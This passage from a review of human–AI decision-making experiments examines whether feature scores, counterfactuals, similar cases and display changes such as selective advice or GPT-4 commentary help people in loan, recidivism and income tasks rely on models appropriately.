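Lenders could also see what each choice is likely to earn. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested this in a pilot with 121 online participants and real Lending Club loans. One group saw only a recommendation, the second also saw the predicted return in dollars from lending and from not lending, and the third also saw feature importance. These scores described the model as a whole, so unlike SHAP or LIME scores, they did not explain the prediction for a particular applicant.

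| Display | Followed correct recommendations | Followed wrong recommendations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 80% | 62% | 65.9% |
| Predicted returns | 84% | 71% | 65.5% |
| Feature importance | 82% | 63% | 66.9% |

With predicted returns, people seemed to follow more of both the correct and the wrong recommendations. The model was right on 8 of the 12 loans, so the benefit of following more correct recommendations roughly cancelled the harm of following more wrong ones. Most of the increase came when the display predicted a loss, which fits the common finding that people weigh losses more heavily than gains. None of the differences between displays was statistically significant. Jakubik and colleagues also had to estimate which decisions were correct, because nobody can observe the return on a loan that was never made.

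### Judges' objections to counterfactuals

In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, lay participants assessing defendants did slightly worse with counterfactuals than with complete lists of SHAP scores. Yacoby and colleagues studied eight sitting judges from two US states, all of whom already used the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that scores defendants' risk before trial. The researchers built realistic cases from Iowa records. The judges read each case with the tool's recommendation, made a decision, and then saw counterfactuals, such as the recommendation for the same defendant with one fewer missed court date.

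At first, all eight mistook the hypothetical changes for facts about the defendant. Some wanted to know what the pending charge was. Others were confused that changes making the recommendation stricter appeared next to changes making it more lenient, since they could not both have happened. A judge who made this mistake in court might detain someone because of a conviction that never took place.

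The judges ignored the counterfactuals once they understood that the changes were hypothetical. "If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?" one asked. After the first four interviews, the researchers added a live presentation on what counterfactuals meant and how to use them. Nearly all of the next four judges could then explain counterfactuals well, but they still didn't use them.

Yacoby and colleagues think legal training is part of the reason. Judges often ask whether an injury would have happened if the defendant had acted differently, which is a question about the defendant's conduct. A counterfactual explanation instead changes the defendant's past to reveal something about the tool. One judge did see a use for such explanations, and would question the tool's calculations if a single small change moved the recommendation several steps.

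The objection could also apply to lending. A rejected applicant can act on knowing that a smaller loan would be approved, but the loan officer has to judge the application as it stands. To use the counterfactual, the officer would have to treat it as information about how sensitive the model is, which the judges didn't do.

### Why the rankings differ

Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025) note in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* that studies have reached inconsistent results even for explanations designed to suit how people reason. The results of the experiments in this section are also inconsistent.

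| Study | Task | Sample | What did best | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Yin | Recidivism | 782 | Feature contributions | Understanding, awareness of uncertainty, calibrated trust |
| Wang and Yin | Forest cover | 561 | No clear winner | The same three criteria |
| Chen and colleagues | Income | 13 | Similar cases with true outcomes | Accuracy |
| Cau and Spano | Loans | 288 | No clear winner | Accuracy |
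| Jakubik and colleagues | Loans | 121 | No clear winner | Accuracy |
| Casolin and colleagues | Bird photographs | 274 | No clear winner | Accuracy |

The studies disagree partly because they used different measures. An explanation can help people understand how a model works without helping them decide, so feature contributions could score higher on Wang and Yin's criteria and still score lower on accuracy. The comparison groups also differed. Chen and colleagues compared assisted decisions with unaided ones, while Wang and Yin's control group saw the model's prediction.

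"Similar cases" also meant something different in each experiment. According to Chen and colleagues, Wang and Yin used only past cases that the model had classified correctly, and always showed one from each predicted class. Their participants therefore never saw the model make a mistake on a similar case, and the two examples may not have been very similar to the case being judged. Cau and Spano showed the model's predictions without the true outcomes, and Casolin and colleagues showed neither predictions nor outcomes. Only Chen and colleagues' participants could see which similar cases the model had got wrong, and theirs is the only one of the four experiments in which similar cases clearly did better.

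This explanation fits the results, but the evidence for it comes from only 13 people and a few decisions. None of these experiments tested it directly, by showing all participants the same neighbours but giving only half the participants the true outcomes.

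## Why agreement can rise without better judgement

Two meta-analyses have pooled experiments that compare predictions with explanations to predictions alone. Both express differences in accuracy in standard deviations so that results from easy and hard tasks can be combined. Haag's 2026 meta-analysis covers 33 studies from 27 reports. People who saw a prediction and an explanation were more accurate than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations (95% interval 0.28 to 0.76), and more accurate than people who saw only the prediction by 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16).

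If participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.09 standard deviations is a difference of 0.9 points. An experiment would need about 1,900 people in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small.

Even the overall gain of 0.09 may be too high. The gain was 0.28 in studies that Haag rated at high risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in those at low risk, where it was not significant. Without the high-risk studies, the overall gain falls to 0.07 and its interval includes zero. The gain was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but these differences are not significant.

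At least eight of Haag's 33 studies used tabular data, such as loan applications and defendants' profiles. Others used hotel reviews or pictures of mushrooms or strawberries, and Haag gives no separate result for tabular data. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) found a gain of 0.07 over predictions alone (−0.15 to 0.30). Six of its 11 comparisons were tabular, but only one of those tested feature scores, in Zhang and colleagues' comparison of two groups of nine people. The paper also reports a figure of 0.01 for tabular data, but this compares explained predictions with no help at all, so it doesn't show what the explanations added.

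So neither meta-analysis isolates the effect of feature scores on tabular decisions. Both also leave out experiments in which the same people worked under several conditions, including the fraud studies.

### When agreement rises

Explanations do not always raise agreement with the model. Agreement did not rise when Alufaisan and colleagues showed people rules, when Zhang and colleagues showed them SHAP bars, or when Nagendran and colleagues showed doctors lists of features. In Bauer and colleagues' study, LIME explanations led participants to give the prediction less weight. Casolin and colleagues highlighted features of bird photographs and found no increase in any form of reliance.

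Agreement did rise in two other studies that Schemmer and colleagues describe. In one by van der Waa and colleagues, people choosing insulin doses followed the model more often when they saw rules or examples, without a significant gain in accuracy. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* by Bansal, Wu and colleagues, which used reviews and law school admission questions, explanations made people more likely to accept the model's answer whether it was right or wrong.

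Bansal and colleagues point out that earlier studies found gains from explanations only when the model alone was more accurate than both the person alone and the best human-model team. When the model is that accurate, following it more often raises accuracy even if people choose at random which predictions to follow, as the agreement formula in the first section implies.

People shown SHAP or LIME scores rarely become better at telling correct predictions from wrong ones, and they sometimes follow more of both. A lack of useful information could explain why their judgement doesn't improve, but not why they follow more predictions.

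### What the scores add to what a person knows

The first section gave Guo and colleagues' argument that feature scores would not help a perfectly rational decision-maker. For someone who knows the case $x$, the model $f$ and the background data $D$, the scores $\phi$ cannot change the probability of the true outcome $y$:

$$P(y\mid x,f,D,\phi)=P(y\mid x,f,D)$$

Users seldom know the model or the background data, so SHAP and LIME scores can teach them something. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that explanations may help people learn which features matter and how to use them. The scores can also help someone who knows a relevant fact that the model lacks.

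Suppose a lender rejects applicants whose predicted risk of default is above 50%. Its model adds up scores on the log-odds scale, where 0 means a 50% risk. Two applicants have the same data.

| | Score |
|---|---|
| Base value | −1.4 |
| Eight-month gap in employment | +1.6 |
| Size of loan | +0.5 |
| Savings | −0.3 |
| Total | +0.4 (60% risk) |

For example, a lender's software might recommend rejecting two loan applicants with the same gap in employment. The first was dismissed, now has only short-term work, and would default. The second took parental leave, returned to the same permanent job, and would repay. The data doesn't include the reason for the gap, and the two displays are identical. A loan officer couldn't tell which prediction is wrong by studying them.

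An officer who knows the reason for the second applicant's employment gap can use the scores. If the gap is unrelated to the applicant's ability to pay, the officer can subtract its score of 1.6, which leaves a total of −1.2, or a risk of 23%. (Subtraction works here because the invented model has no interactions. It amounts to giving the applicant an average employment record.) The officer couldn't tell from the 60% alone whether the gap mattered. If the gap had contributed only 0.2 to the same total, the risk without it would be 55%, and the recommendation would not change.

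Most of the experiments gave people the same columns as the model and no outside facts. In Zhang and colleagues' income experiment, people tended to make mistakes on the same cases as the model. Both points fit the information account, but neither tests it directly. A direct test would give half the participants relevant information the model lacks, and show the scores to half of each group. If the scores helped both groups equally, or helped neither, a lack of outside facts would not be the main obstacle.

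### Whether a person can check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the prediction, and that for most tasks no kind of explanation makes this easy. A person can check a proposed route through a maze by following it, but can't check a predicted loan default until the loan is due.

A feature list does allow some narrower checks. A large score for savings gives the officer a good reason to check that figure first against a bank statement, which could catch a data-entry error. This check doesn't show whether people with those savings and that employment record usually default. Past cases with known outcomes come closer to showing that, which may be why similar cases helped participants in Chen and colleagues' study notice the model's mistakes.

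But verification is probably too strict a requirement. The loan officer in the example never verifies that the second applicant will repay, but is still right to lower the risk from 60% to 23%. Wang and Yin's recidivism experiment also fits poorly with Fok and Weld's account, because signed feature scores helped participants adjust their trust even though they couldn't check whether a defendant would reoffend. The scores met each of the three criteria less reliably on forest cover, which participants also couldn't check, so familiarity with the subject seems to matter as well. More results like the one on recidivism would count against the verification account, as would a finding that people ignore errors even when the explanation makes them easy to check.

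### Sensible reasons for wrong predictions

A familiar feature at the top of a list looks like a good reason for the prediction, but it may look just as good when the prediction is wrong. How much a sensible-looking list should reassure someone depends on how often such lists accompany each kind of prediction. Let $m$ be the model's accuracy, and let $q_c$ and $q_w$ be the shares of correct and wrong predictions whose explanations look sensible. After seeing a sensible explanation, the odds that the prediction is correct are

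$$\frac{m}{1-m}\times\frac{q_c}{q_w}$$

Suppose the model is right 75% of the time, and explanations look sensible for 80% of its correct predictions and 75% of its wrong ones. A sensible explanation should raise a person's confidence in the prediction only from 75% to 76%. Someone who assumed that sensible explanations were twice as common for correct predictions as for wrong ones would raise their confidence to 86%. An odd-looking explanation should lower confidence only to 71%, so people who reject every prediction with an odd explanation would do worse than if they accepted those predictions.

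The closest evidence comes from a study of written explanations. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested language-model explanations of varying persuasiveness. The explanations appeared to make people rely on the predictions more, without meaningfully improving their accuracy or how well their confidence matched it. Reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on correct ones. Because the predictions were fairly accurate, equal rises should still have improved people's accuracy slightly, but the experiment may have been unable to detect such a small gain.

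Findings about persuasive prose may not apply to feature scores, which have given mixed results. The fraud analysts became more confident with some real lists but not with placebo lists, which suggests that plausible content reassured them. But SHAP bars on income data often showed sensible features, such as marital status, and did not raise agreement with the model. Researchers could test the effect of plausibility by showing people both sensible and odd lists for correct and incorrect predictions. If odd lists raised agreement as much as sensible ones, plausibility would not be the cause.

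### The cost of checking

People may also accept a prediction because checking it isn't worth the trouble. Checking pays when

$$(1-m)\,r\,b>c$$

where $r$ is the share of the model's mistakes that a check would reveal, $b$ is the value of fixing one and $c$ is the cost of the check.

In Zhang and colleagues' income experiment, fixing a mistake was worth 7 cents, and the model was wrong in 25% of cases. If studying the bars helped someone fix one in five of those mistakes (an invented figure), it would be worth an average of 0.35 cents per case, or about one second of their time at $12 an hour. If the model were wrong in only 5% of cases, it would be worth about a fifth of a second.

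Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this idea with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). People followed fewer of the AI's wrong answers when the explanation made the answers easy to check. Mazes favour this result because a person who makes the effort to check will find the mistake.

An explanation might also lead people to put less effort into examining the case itself. Schemmer and colleagues review an experiment by Carton and colleagues in which people looked for abusive online comments with the suspicious words highlighted. The highlighting tended to make them miss more abusive comments and wrongly flag fewer harmless ones. Carton and colleagues suspect that people skipped the unhighlighted text. People shown a list of six features out of 111 could likewise skip the rest.

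Low effort does not seem to be the whole problem, because people who spent longer did no better. The fraud analysts took longer with TreeSHAP than with the model's score alone, but were no more accurate. Liu and colleagues' participants also spent longer when they had what-if controls, without a gain. Both groups may have spent the extra time on something other than checking, but the results fit better with the displays containing little that would help them find mistakes. A study that paid people much more for correct answers would help separate the two explanations. If they then studied the scores closely and still caught no more mistakes, effort would not be the main limit.

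### Adding up the bars

Even people who study the scores carefully may use them in a way that can't reveal a mistake. Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, asked 20 university students to think aloud while guessing a model's predictions about wine quality, forest cover or income. Each case had five features. All the students who saw signed feature scores, shown as bars, came to weigh the bars for one answer against the bars for the other, usually starting with the largest. One approximated this by counting the bars on each side.

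Students who saw only the scores that supported the prediction, with the opposing scores set to zero, used more varied methods. Some recalled earlier cases with similar values on the most important features. Some worked out a direction for each feature and then added up the scores. Others looked for patterns in the importance scores and ignored the feature values, which is a mistake because a feature's importance depends on its value.

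SHAP scores and the base value add up to the model's output, so a person who decides by adding them up will always agree with the model and be exactly as accurate as it is. The sum matches the model's output even when the prediction is wrong, so it isn't an independent check, though it can feel like one.

Someone who counts positive and negative scores instead of adding them may reject a prediction because of how the model divided its evidence among the features, which doesn't suggest an error. For example, if the base value is zero and the scores are +0.9, −0.2, −0.2 and −0.1, the sum is +0.4, which favours "yes", but three of the four scores are negative, so the count favours "no".

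Rawshan and colleagues then tested 335 online participants. Those who had practised with feature scores generally guessed the model's predictions better than those who had never seen the scores, even after the scores were taken away. So people did learn something about the model. The researchers also simulated each method on a computer and matched the simulations to participants' answers. Adding was the only method that fitted people who could see signed scores, apart from some participants whose answers looked random (14.2% across all conditions).

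That match is not conclusive. The simulation gave participants' actual answers a higher probability than three ordinary machine-learning models did. But a small neural network did better on BIC, a measure that penalises extra parameters, scoring 21.3 against the simulation's 25.7 with signed scores (lower is better). The students' own descriptions are stronger evidence that people add up the bars.

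The larger problem is that the task was forward simulation, in which participants guess what the model will predict, and adding up the scores is the right way to do that. In a real decision the prediction is already on the screen, so people have little reason to add them up. Buçinca and colleagues had shown with photographs of meals that results from a guessing task may not carry over to decisions. Chen and colleagues' participants, who were judging real incomes, compared individual bars with their own expectations and rarely noticed when positive and negative bars nearly cancelled out. Rawshan and colleagues say that people's methods may change with the task and that real decisions still need testing. If people judging the true outcome rarely add up the scores, as Chen and colleagues' small sample suggests, this account would explain little of the rise in agreement.

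### Missing information or unused information

These causes call for different remedies, so it helps to know whether people lacked the information to do better or had it and didn't use it. Guo and colleagues' reliance loss and discrimination loss, described in the first section, can help tell these two cases apart.

The baseline $R_\varnothing$ is the score from always using the person's first answer or always using the model's, whichever is better overall. The benchmark $R$ is an ideal decision-maker's score when choosing between the two case by case. The difference, $\Delta=R-R_\varnothing$, is the most that choosing well could add. If $R^m$ is the best possible score for someone who follows the model as often as the real person does, and $B$ is the real person's score, then

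$$\text{reliance loss}=\frac{R-R^m}{\Delta},\qquad \text{discrimination loss}=\frac{R^m-B}{\Delta}$$

Suppose a person and a model disagree on 100 cases in a yes/no task. Fifty of the cases have a visible warning sign, and the model is right in 15 of them. The other 50 have no warning sign, and the model is right in 45. Always following the model gives 60 correct answers, and following it only when there is no warning sign gives 80, so $\Delta$ is 20. Now suppose that people ignore the sign, and that an explanation makes them follow the model in 80 of the disagreements instead of 70.

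| | Model followed | Correct | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal decision-maker | 50 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| People without explanation | 70 | 54 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| People with explanation | 80 | 56 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Agreement rises, accuracy improves slightly and discrimination loss falls, although people are no better at choosing when to follow the model. The loss falls because someone who follows the model almost every time has few chances to choose wrongly, and it is zero by definition for someone who always follows it. A fall in discrimination loss is therefore evidence of better judgement only if people follow the model about as often as before.

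The value of $\Delta$ helps separate the causes. If it is close to zero, the person's own answers add almost nothing to the model's, so no display could do much to help the person choose between them. Guo and colleagues found this in Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, where always following the model beat people's performance in nearly every condition. If $\Delta$ is large and people still choose badly, low effort or misplaced trust in a plausible explanation becomes a more likely cause.

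The law school questions in Bansal and colleagues' experiment were closer to this second case. People followed the model more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this caused only a small loss in performance. Most of the loss came from following the model on the wrong questions, and explanations did not significantly reduce either kind of loss. Guo and colleagues conclude that explanations should help people see when the model is likely to be right, whereas LIME and SHAP describe only how it reached its answer.

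In the third reanalysed experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, people assessed defendants from tabular profiles. Those who gave their own estimate before seeing the model's had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. The experiment varied when people saw the model's prediction and did not test feature scores.

The benchmark is hard to estimate because, when nearly every case is unique, researchers can't tell from the data how often the model is right on cases of that kind. For their main figures, Guo and colleagues assume the ideal decision-maker could have predicted the observed answers, which exaggerates how well anyone could have done. They report reaching the same conclusions with a more cautious method that groups similar cases.

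Their approach does avoid blaming people for reasonable decisions that turn out badly. Fok and Weld make the same distinction between outcome-graded reliance, which depends on whether the prediction was correct, and strategy-graded reliance, which depends on whether the model was more likely than the person to be right. An officer who would be right 60% of the time on a case makes a good choice by following a model that is right 90% of the time, even if the model is wrong about that applicant.

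## Changes to the display and the order of work

A different display or order of work might help people who have the information they need but misjudge when to follow the model. Researchers have asked people to decide before seeing advice, withheld advice that was unlikely to help, shown how often the model errs, added written commentary and chosen features that readers understand. Accuracy improved most clearly when software selected which advice or comments people saw. Nearly all the participants were members of the public.

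### Deciding before seeing the advice

People who decide before seeing the model's prediction have to examine the case themselves, and can then compare their own answer with the model's. In Green and Chen's March 2019 experiment, participants who decided first made the best risk estimates. Spillner and colleagues cite two later experiments with less clear benefits. Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that deciding first and similar measures reduced over-reliance more than a simple explanation did, but participants liked them less. In a 2022 study of clinical imaging, Fogliato and colleagues found that people who answered first agreed with the model less often, which isn't a benefit by itself.

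In their study of student dropout, Spillner and colleagues collected data from people who decided before seeing the model's prediction and people who decided after, but analysed only the first group. Their results therefore show what changes people's minds but not whether deciding first helps. When the model's prediction differed from a participant's first answer, the participant switched 48% of the time if the prediction was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong.

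Compared with showing the prediction alone, adding feature scores as a bar chart multiplied the odds that participants switched to the model's answer by 4.9, and adding them as text multiplied the odds by 6.5. Coloured highlights in the data table had no significant effect. More switching did not lead to better choices. Participants with no AI experience who read the text version switched to 77% of the model's correct answers and 73% of its wrong ones. Those with experience who saw bar charts switched to 53% of the correct answers and 59% of the wrong ones.

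The size of these effects is uncertain, with a 95% interval for bar charts that runs from 1.2 to 21. Some of the difference may also come from a change in the study's method. The prediction-only group saw suggestions scripted by the researchers, but the team tested the bar charts and text in a later round, with a real model and SHAP.

Many participants barely looked at the explanations. The researchers hid an instruction in one explanation, and 87% of the people who saw that explanation missed the instruction. The model's prediction had matched all of their answers on that case. In general, participants spent about half as long on the advice when it matched their first answer.

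Deciding first may also make people harder to correct. Each doubling of the time people spent on their first answer lowered the odds of switching by about 13%. (The paper gives 18%, but its coefficient implies an 18% drop for a 2.7-fold increase in time.) Doctors in Festor and colleagues' simulated ward also prescribed before seeing the advice, but the experiment had no comparison group that saw the advice first.

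### Showing advice only when it is likely to help

In Green and Chen's data, people's first estimates were closer to the outcome than the risk model's in 36% of cases, and seeing the risk model's estimate made 32% of those worse. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tried to prevent this by training a second model to determine when to show the risk model's estimate. They trained it on 6,250 earlier estimates, each labelled by whether the person or the risk model had come closer to the outcome. Its inputs for each new defendant were the profile, the person's first estimate and the risk model's estimate.

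The 1,096 online participants each assessed 50 defendants from the ICPSR data. In the table, a false alarm is an estimate above 30% for a defendant who kept the terms of release, and a miss is an estimate of 30% or less for one who broke them.

| When people saw the model's estimate | Prediction score | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | 52.6% | 36.3% |
| Always, after their own estimate | 0.770 | 38.0% | 41.8% |
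| At random times | 0.755 | 39.4% | 43.6% |
| When the second model chose | 0.781 | 22.9% | 51.4% |
| Only when it was closer to the outcome | 0.825 | 19.6% | 37.5% |

Selective advice significantly improved the prediction score compared with constant advice. Showing advice at random times did not, so showing less advice isn't enough to improve the score. The last row is an upper limit because perfect timing requires knowing the outcome in advance.

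Calculated from these rates, d′, which measures how well people told the two groups of defendants apart, rose from about 0.51 with constant advice to 0.71 with selective advice. The threshold $c$ also rose, from 0.05 to 0.39, meaning people were less willing to call someone high risk. A court that worries most about missed violations might therefore prefer constant advice.

The way Noti and Chen trained the second model may explain the higher threshold, because their training rule favours leaving low estimates alone. Suppose a person estimates a defendant's risk at 10% and the risk model correctly estimates 30%. The person's estimate will be closer to the outcome for the 70% of such defendants who keep the terms. The second model would therefore learn to withhold the advice, even though the risk model's estimate has a higher expected prediction score (0.79) than the person's (0.75).

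The improvement also looks smaller compared with a simple benchmark. As in Green and Chen's experiment, answering 30% every time would score about 0.78, almost the same as people with selective advice. The risk model alone scored about 0.80. Noti and Chen report that people with selective advice beat the model on a linear score, which subtracts the distance between the estimate and the outcome from 1, but that score rewards extreme answers. Estimating 0% for every defendant would score 0.67 (the share who kept the terms), higher than any group in the experiment.

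People gave advice much more weight when they saw it rarely. They moved 81% of the way towards the model's estimate when the second model chose when to show it, 77% when the timing was random, and 32% when they always saw it. The advice was a risk score without feature scores. Noti and Chen say that the method still needs testing with judges and clinicians.

### Showing how often the model errs

Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, trained a decision tree to predict where an income model would be wrong, instead of explaining the model's predictions. The tree sorted people into groups by their features. Participants saw the model's accuracy for "similar individuals", such as 82.5%, next to its overall accuracy of 80%, but they didn't see the tree or its reasons. This resembles the track record that the fraud analysts wanted on their screens.

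The 272 online participants judged whether 40 Californians earned more than $80,000, with feedback after each answer.

| Help | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| Prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction and a note that the model is 80% accurate | 79.6% |
| Prediction and confidence score | 82.5% |
| Prediction and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than the group without help, which the researchers recruited separately. The gain from the similar-people figure over the prediction alone could easily be due to chance (p about 0.15, calculated from the published standard errors). The evidence for a gain from the confidence score is slightly stronger (p about 0.04). Both groups averaged more than the model's 80%, which is unusual in these experiments.

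Participants followed the number on the screen even when it was misleading. The researchers chose eight cases that the model got wrong, four with a suitably low figure and four with a misleadingly high one. Compared with the prediction alone, the similar-people figure lowered the odds of following the model by about 45% in the cases with a low figure and nearly doubled them in the cases with a high figure. The confidence score had much the same effects.

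Behzad and colleagues suggest that the similar-people figure calibrated trust slightly better than the confidence score, but the differences weren't significant. They also chose cases where both numbers were above 80% or both were below it, so the experiment couldn't show whether the tree helps people catch errors that they would miss with a confidence score, which would be the main reason to build one. The experiment had no condition with feature scores.

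### Commentary from a language model

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Text to Trust*, had GPT-4 write a comment on each feature of a case, for example that ten years of education makes a high income less likely. They gave GPT-4 the case and the model's prediction but no information on how the model reached it, so a comment could stress a feature that the model barely used. They also told GPT-4 in the prompt that the purpose was to increase trust in the advice.

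The team first gave online participants either the prediction alone, the prediction with all the comments at once, or the prediction with comments one at a time in random order. The income task had 134 participants and the recidivism task had 150. The comments did not significantly change accuracy, over-reliance or under-reliance on either task.

The researchers then built a system to choose the comments. It predicts what the person would answer alone and combines that with the model's prediction to get a target answer, which tends to be more accurate than either. It uses data on how earlier participants reacted to pick the comment most likely to move the person towards the target, and stops when no remaining comment seems likely to help.

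A new experiment had 447 participants for the income task and 397 for the recidivism task. Chosen comments reduced over-reliance (agreement with wrong predictions) compared with the prediction alone on both tasks (p = 0.028 for income and 0.002 for recidivism), without significantly changing under-reliance. Accuracy was significantly higher than in the prediction-only group on income (p < 0.001), but the paper reports no such gain on recidivism.

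Another group saw the comments in order of the features' LIME scores, largest first. Participants with chosen comments were more accurate than this group on both tasks, though the differences were only just significant (p = 0.041 and 0.047). Those with chosen comments also read fewer of them, about three per income case compared with five. In a follow-up where both groups read similar numbers, the chosen comments still led to higher accuracy, so reading fewer comments doesn't explain the gain.

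The comments may have worked mainly by passing on the target answer. On income cases, 64% of the chosen comments supported the model's prediction when the target matched it, but only 11% did when the target differed. A participant who read three comments against a prediction in effect got a second opinion from a more accurate system. No group saw the target answer directly, so the experiment can't show whether the comments improved people's reasoning or just steered them. Li and colleagues warn that someone could use the same method to push people towards biased decisions.

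### Conversations about loan applications

A conversation lets people ask for the explanation they want. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 306 online participants, who each judged ten loan applications before and after seeing a prediction. One group got no explanation. Another had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including SHAP, counterfactuals and what-if controls. The other three groups got the same explanations through a chat. The first chat had scripted replies, the second was also scripted but referred to the features participants had called important, and the third was run by GPT-4.

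| Display | Accuracy | Agreement with the model | Kept a correct answer against wrong advice | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62% | 74% | 57% | 22 |
| Dashboard | 65% | 86% | 29% | 34 |
| Scripted chat | 67% | 89% | 23% | 52 |
| Scripted chat about the person's own reasons | 64% | 85% | 26% | 45 |
| GPT-4 chat | 63% | 89% | 11% | 62 |

All four explanation displays significantly increased agreement with the model, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.059). The model was right on 70% of the loans, so every group would have been more accurate if it had always followed the model.

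By the formulas in the first section, participants accepted about 76% of correct predictions and 70% of wrong ones when they saw the prediction alone, and about 87% and 93% with the GPT-4 chat. They spent 40 more minutes with the chat but were no better at telling correct predictions from wrong ones.

People didn't learn more about the model from GPT-4's fluent answers either. When asked which three features had mattered most to their decision, participants in the GPT-4 group matched the SHAP ranking significantly less well than the other explanation groups did. He and colleagues suggest that the conversations gave people an illusion of understanding. They added the GPT-4 condition after planning the main experiment, so comparisons with the other groups are more tentative.

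### Choosing features that readers understand

A score for "serum creatinine" is of little use to someone who doesn't know what creatinine is. In *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025) developed a questionnaire to identify hard-to-understand features before anyone trains a model. It has eight statements for numerical features and nine for categorical ones, and people rate each from 1 to 5. The statements cover whether people understand the feature, how it is measured and how it relates to the outcome. The researchers tested the scale on 1,440 people, but it measures only how well people think they understand a feature.

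In *Improving Explanations* (April 2026), Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues used the ratings to select features for two models, one predicting which customers would leave a phone company and the other who smokes. For each model, they took the ten most informative features and kept the five that people understood best. Accuracy stayed high, but nobody evaluated the resulting explanations.

The October follow-up, *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, added that evaluation. For smoking, selecting for understandability replaced creatinine and a liver enzyme with age and weight. Software then turned each model's SHAP scores into sentences. Sixty people compared pairs of explanations and judged the version with more understandable features easier to understand in 185 of 300 choices for phone customers and 200 of 300 for smoking.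 Another 59 people rated the explanations one at a time on a scale from 10 to 50. The average ratings differed by 1.03 and 0.08 points, and neither difference was significant.

Rossberg and colleagues report that choosing understandable features caused almost no loss of performance, but both models they compared had only five features. In predicting smoking, both had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on smokers and on non-smokers) of about 75.5%, while a model using all 24 features reached 83.1%. Cutting the list to five reduced accuracy much more than choosing understandable features did. Participants judged the explanations but made no decisions with them. They were members of the public, and a doctor might well prefer the version with creatinine.
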